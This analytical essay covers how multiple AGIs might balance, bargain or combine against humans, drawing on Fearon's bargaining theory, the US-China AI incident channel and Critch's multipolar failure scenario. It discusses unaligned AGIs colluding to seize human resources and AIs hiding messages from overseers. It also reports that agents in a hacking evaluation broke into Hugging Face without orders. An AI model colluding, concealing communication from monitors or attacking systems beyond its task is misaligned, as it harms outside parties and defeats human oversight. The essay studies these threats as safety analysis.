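Governments also need to know whether an apparent attack is deliberate. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced regular talks on AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. Their official statements were almost the same, except that the American one used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence," while the Chinese one referred to AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and left unclear which incidents it would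 cover and what each side would share.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. This is plausible, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If similar agents got into a Chinese power company's computers, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the American government had sent them. An early warning from Washington, with evidence, could prevent retaliation for an accident. But a government that had ordered the attack could call it an accident too, so the warning would help most if China could check it. Triolo says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on.

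In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump and Xi Jinping announced no major breakthrough when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, though by the Chinese account they promised more cooperation on AI. Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to some advanced chips over China's objections, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

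Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't launch major military operations on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a rule might stop two automated systems from starting a war before anyone noticed. But it wouldn't stop a president from approving a disarming strike that an AI had planned, and neither country could easily tell whether the other's officers were making real decisions or just accepting their AI's recommendations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

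## Whether many AGIs would balance, bargain or combine against humans

When the United States and China negotiate, the two sides are clear. With ten or fifty AGIs, the sides would depend on who allied with whom. We can use the cost ratio, R, to work out which alliances could win a war, but not which ones would form.

### Siding with the weak or the strong

Weaker states often unite against the strongest one, which political scientists call balancing. They can also join the strongest in the hope of protection or a share of what it conquers, which is called bandwagoning. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist of balancing, expected states to prefer the weaker side because the stronger one threatens them. A state that helps the strongest power win also has to trust it afterwards.

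If three AGIs have 45, 30 and 25 units of resources and R is 1, the strongest can overrun either of the others alone but not both together, because they have 55 units combined. If the weakest helped it conquer the middle one, the strongest could end up with 75 units and could then overrun the weakest without help. If the weakest thought one move ahead, it would therefore side with the middle one to balance against the strongest.

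With a different R, the alliance might be pointless. If R is 2, the strongest would need 50 units to overrun even the weakest, so each of the other two is safe alone. If R is one half, 28 units could overrun the two allies combined, so uniting wouldn't protect them. Balancing protects these AGIs only if R is between about 0.8 and 1.8.

Stephen Walt, another political scientist, argued that states judge how threatening a rival is by its distance, offensive weapons and apparent aggressiveness, as well as its resources. AGIs that fight through computer networks would have less information to judge by, because distance would matter little and their rivals' intentions might be hard to read. They could easily misjudge whom to fear, as Cortés's allies did when they helped the Spanish against the Aztecs.

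AGIs could also side with the strongest because they lack time to form an alliance against it. If the strongest of three AGIs can defeat each rival in two days and an alliance takes a week to arrange, the weakest may do better by offering the strongest its help at once. Or it may stay out and hope the other two exhaust each other. Joining the strongest AGI would be much safer if that AGI could make a promise it was unable to break, so the choice of side depends partly on whether AGIs can trust one another's promises.

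### Why rivals fight when they could agree

War destroys things, so both sides would gain by agreeing in advance on the division the war would have produced. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asks why they fight instead.

In his example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Alternatively, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both do better with any split between $31–$69 and $69–$31. More generally, if A would win with probability p, and the war would cost A and B the fractions c₁ and c₂ of what is at stake, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between

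p − c₁ and p + c₂.

This holds as long as neither side enjoys gambling and they can divide the stakes. Fearon thinks rational rivals fail to reach such a deal mainly because they have private information or can't trust each other's promises.

**Private information.** If both people in the example were certain they would win, each would value fighting at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. Fully rational rivals with the same information should agree on the odds, so at least one must know something the other doesn't. It could share what it knows, but it may have reasons to bluff or keep its plans secret, and its rival has reasons not to believe it. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately, and the Japanese knew far more about both armies. But they couldn't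 explain how they planned to win without making it harder to win.

An AGI that had found a secret flaw in its rival's software would be in the same position. It could prove its strength by revealing the flaw, but then the rival would fix it.

A large first-strike advantage can prevent a deal even when both sides have complete information, because no split can give both of them as much as they expect from attacking first. Both would still prefer an even split to a war, but neither could trust the other not to attack.

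Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been enough to cause a war. European leaders before 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks the advantage more likely leaves fewer workable deals and so makes other disputes more dangerous.

A change in power can have a similar effect. Suppose two AGIs share resources worth 100 a year for ten years, and each would lose 100 in a war. They are equally strong this year, but from next year one of them, the leader, would win a war 80% of the time. If the other, the follower, fights now, it can expect 400 (half of 1,000, minus 100). If it waits, the most the leader can give it this year is 100. After that, fighting would be worth only 80 to the follower (20% of 900, minus 100), so the leader would have no reason to offer much more than 80. Waiting is therefore worth about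 180, and the follower attacks. Both would prefer a deal that gave the follower 450 over the ten years to a war, but once the leader was stronger, it would have no reason to keep to it.

The follower in this example may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack because, as Fearon explains, a declining state may fear the peace it will have to accept later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies his theory to states racing to build superintelligence and considers untrustworthy promises the more important of the two problems. A leader might avoid such a war by giving away some of its growing advantage, for example by sharing chips or its best model. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, partly for this reason.

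Some prizes also look impossible to divide, such as control of a world that can have only one ruler. Fearon gives this explanation less weight, because rivals can usually compensate each other or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are commitment problems. Two AGIs could avoid the damage of fighting by holding a lottery with the same odds as a war, but this would work only if the loser accepted the result.

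### Whether AGIs could trust one another

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both obstacles apply to AGIs, which is why their Lag-Attack-Defense model leaves out bargaining. They argue that a follower has no reason to make concessions, because the leader could accept them and attack anyway. Concessions would also make the leader stronger relative to the follower, and so more tempted to attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for exceptions. If trade is valuable enough, the leader may prefer trading with a follower to defeating it. The follower could make this more likely by supplying, in installments, something that only it can produce. Developers might also build AGIs that tell the truth and keep their bargains. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that such AGIs would not be maximizing expected utility, which means choosing whatever gives the best average result by their own values. This claim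 seems too strong, since an AGI's values could include keeping its word.

Critics of this pessimism point out that AIs, unlike governments, might be able to read each other's code. In the simplest arrangement, each AI hands its decisions to a program that keeps the peace if the other side's program is identical and attacks otherwise. If both sides use it, they stay at peace, and neither gains by switching to a more aggressive program, because the other side would see the change and attack. This would solve the problem of trust without a world government to enforce the deal.

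To rely on reading each other's code, each side must know that the code it has read is the code that actually runs on every copy of the other AI. Today's AI systems consist largely of billions of numbers that people struggle to interpret, and nobody knows whether an AGI could do much better with a rival of equal ability. An AI could also keep a second copy elsewhere with different instructions.

Inspection can be dangerous if attacking is easy, because an AI that shows a rival its code may also show it where to break in. Unless its defenses are strong, the AI has to choose between earning the rival's trust and staying safe. The AGIs that are easiest to attack may therefore be the least able to verify an agreement, even though they need one most.

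AIs could end up at war even if they always kept their promises. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* assumes that AIs make only fully credible commitments and have no private information, which removes both of Fearon's obstacles. But if two AIs each commit to fighting unless they get 60 out of 100, and neither sees the other's commitment in time, they have to fight. The economist Thomas Schelling described the same problem with two people bargaining by letter, who each sign a binding demand before receiving the other's.

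AIs could add a rule that if their demands conflict, they fall back on some other division. Each would want a fallback that favored itself, but even a poor fallback is better than war. They would have to add the rule before making their demands, so the programs people write for early AIs may matter a great deal. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) list several conditions for such work to be effective. One is that AGIs would not solve the problem themselves.

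A reader of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft suggested that AIs that could make unbreakable agreements might in effect merge into a single power. For example, two AIs with a 60% and a 40% chance of winning a war could instead build a successor that gave 60% of its effort to the first's aims and 40% to the second's. Neither would lose anything to fighting, and the successor would have no reason to betray either set of aims. A world that began with many AGIs would then have a singleton, formed by agreement rather than by war.

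People would have a place in the agreement only if they, or AIs that served them, had something to bargain with. Goldstein argues that both of Fearon's obstacles are especially likely between AIs and humans, partly because people find it hard to measure what AIs can do or understand how they work. People also can't let AIs inspect their brains. AIs might therefore learn to trust one another long before AIs and people learn to trust each other.

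### The argument that many AGIs are safer

Despite these dangers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think people would be safer with several AGIs than with one. In their example, each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If a single AGI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of living under an aligned ruler. If many AGIs survive, about 10% of them should be aligned.

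If each of ten independent AGIs has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With 50 AGIs, it is over 99%. People might also survive as junior partners in a coalition, as small states sometimes do, even if most of its members didn't share human values.

But humans may not have enough AGI allies. If aligned AGIs hold 10% of the world's resources and the AGIs holding the other 90% unite against them, the aligned ones are safe only if R is at least 9. If the others are split into nine equal rival groups, an R of 1 is enough to hold off any one of them. The argument therefore depends on the offense-defense balance and on how well unaligned AGIs cooperate.

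**AGIs built the same way may all be unaligned.** The calculation assumes that whether each AGI is aligned is independent of the others. If all 50 come from the same methods and data, they may all be aligned or all be unaligned, and the chance of having even one aligned AGI falls back to one in ten. That chance depends on the number of truly different designs, so if the 50 come from five such designs, it is 41%. The reader who raised the possibility of unbreakable agreements also doubted that ten AGIs would include exactly one friendly one, arguing that alignment is more likely to work for nearly all of them or for almost none.

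This objection removes most of the advantage of having many AGIs, but it doesn't by itself make one AGI safer. More variety among AGIs would help, though Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that it could make them harder to align with the same method.

**Humans may be harmed in the crossfire.** AGIs that fight one another could destroy farms, power stations and cities without intending to harm people. Suppose there is a 40% chance that aligned AGIs can protect people from the others, but also a 2% chance each year of a war that kills everyone anyway. People then have about a 33% chance of being alive after ten years, compared with 10% under a single winner. Their chance falls to 10% after about 69 years, and beyond that they would have been more likely to survive under a single winner.

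Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that frequent wars could reverse their conclusion. The comparison is a little unfair to a world of many AGIs, because a single winner might also kill many people while fighting its way to power. Still, people will benefit in the long run from a peace among many AGIs only if it lasts or leads to a stable agreement.

**Unaligned AGIs may agree among themselves.** If AGIs are good at bargaining, they will probably fight less, but they will also find it easier to combine against people. For example, unaligned AGIs that held 90% of the world's resources could agree to take the other 10% and share it.

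The AGIs might not attack people if defense is strong. If R is 3, they would need 30 units of attacking forces to overrun the 10 units that protect people. If they expected to lose most of those forces, their losses would exceed their gains, and people might keep a tenth of the world's resources, which would be enough to live very well. If R is one half, overrunning the same 10 units would take only five, and people would have little to bargain with. Strong defense therefore helps people in negotiations even if nobody ever attacks. An AGI that cared about the very distant future might still accept the heavier losses, because it could use the conquered resources for millions of years.

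People who watch for such agreements might miss them. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argue that AIs could hide messages inside ordinary conversation so well that an overseer who read every word wouldn't notice. They also argue that testing each AI separately isn't enough, because individually safe AIs can form an unsafe group. They present secret collusion as technically possible, but don't claim that people already see it often.

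### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI hadn't told them to attack it.

AI agents can attack outsiders without orders from their developer. A friendly minority of AIs could protect people from such an attack only if those AIs noticed it and acted in time.

The break-in is much weaker evidence about whether rival systems would cooperate. All the agents came from one company, so they were more like members of a team than hostile powers. They didn't have to overcome Fearon's obstacles, because no agent stood to lose its independence if another broke its word. An AI built by a Chinese company and one built by an American company might have refused to cooperate, or reported each other. A closer test would give agents from several developers conflicting aims, then let them gain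 by working together against the people who run the test.

### How people could lose without an attack

Andrew Critch argues that people could lose control even if no AI attacks or disobeys anyone. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), he imagines software that does the work of company managers. Companies that adopt it decide faster and outcompete those that still wait for people to make decisions. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and their human directors can no longer follow what they do. The automated economy gradually uses up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, clean water and eventually oxygen.

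The speed of this process depends on how much human involvement slows a company's growth. If companies that wait for human approval grow by 10% a year, those that don't grow by 30%, and the faster group starts with a tenth of the economy, that group will have half of it after about 13 years and 90% after about 26. This could happen without any company wanting it, as long as each one acts to keep its customers.

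Owners might not change course even if obedient AIs warned them and they fully understood the danger, because any owner who slowed down alone would lose business. The owners would need a rule that applied to all of them, and governments might hesitate to impose one if it let other countries get ahead. An AI can also obey its owner without being aligned with humanity, since it can faithfully increase one company's profits while the combined effect of many AIs doing the same harms everyone.

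Restoring the balance of power among AGIs wouldn't solve this problem, because equally powerful AGIs can compete just as hard. Strong defense could help indirectly. A country that nobody can conquer can keep people in charge of its companies and accept slower growth, at least until a rival has more than R times its resources. If attack is easy, a country that slows down could lose its independence much sooner. But even a perfectly defended country would have to stop its own companies from pushing people aside, and its government might not want to if it depended on taxes from those companies.
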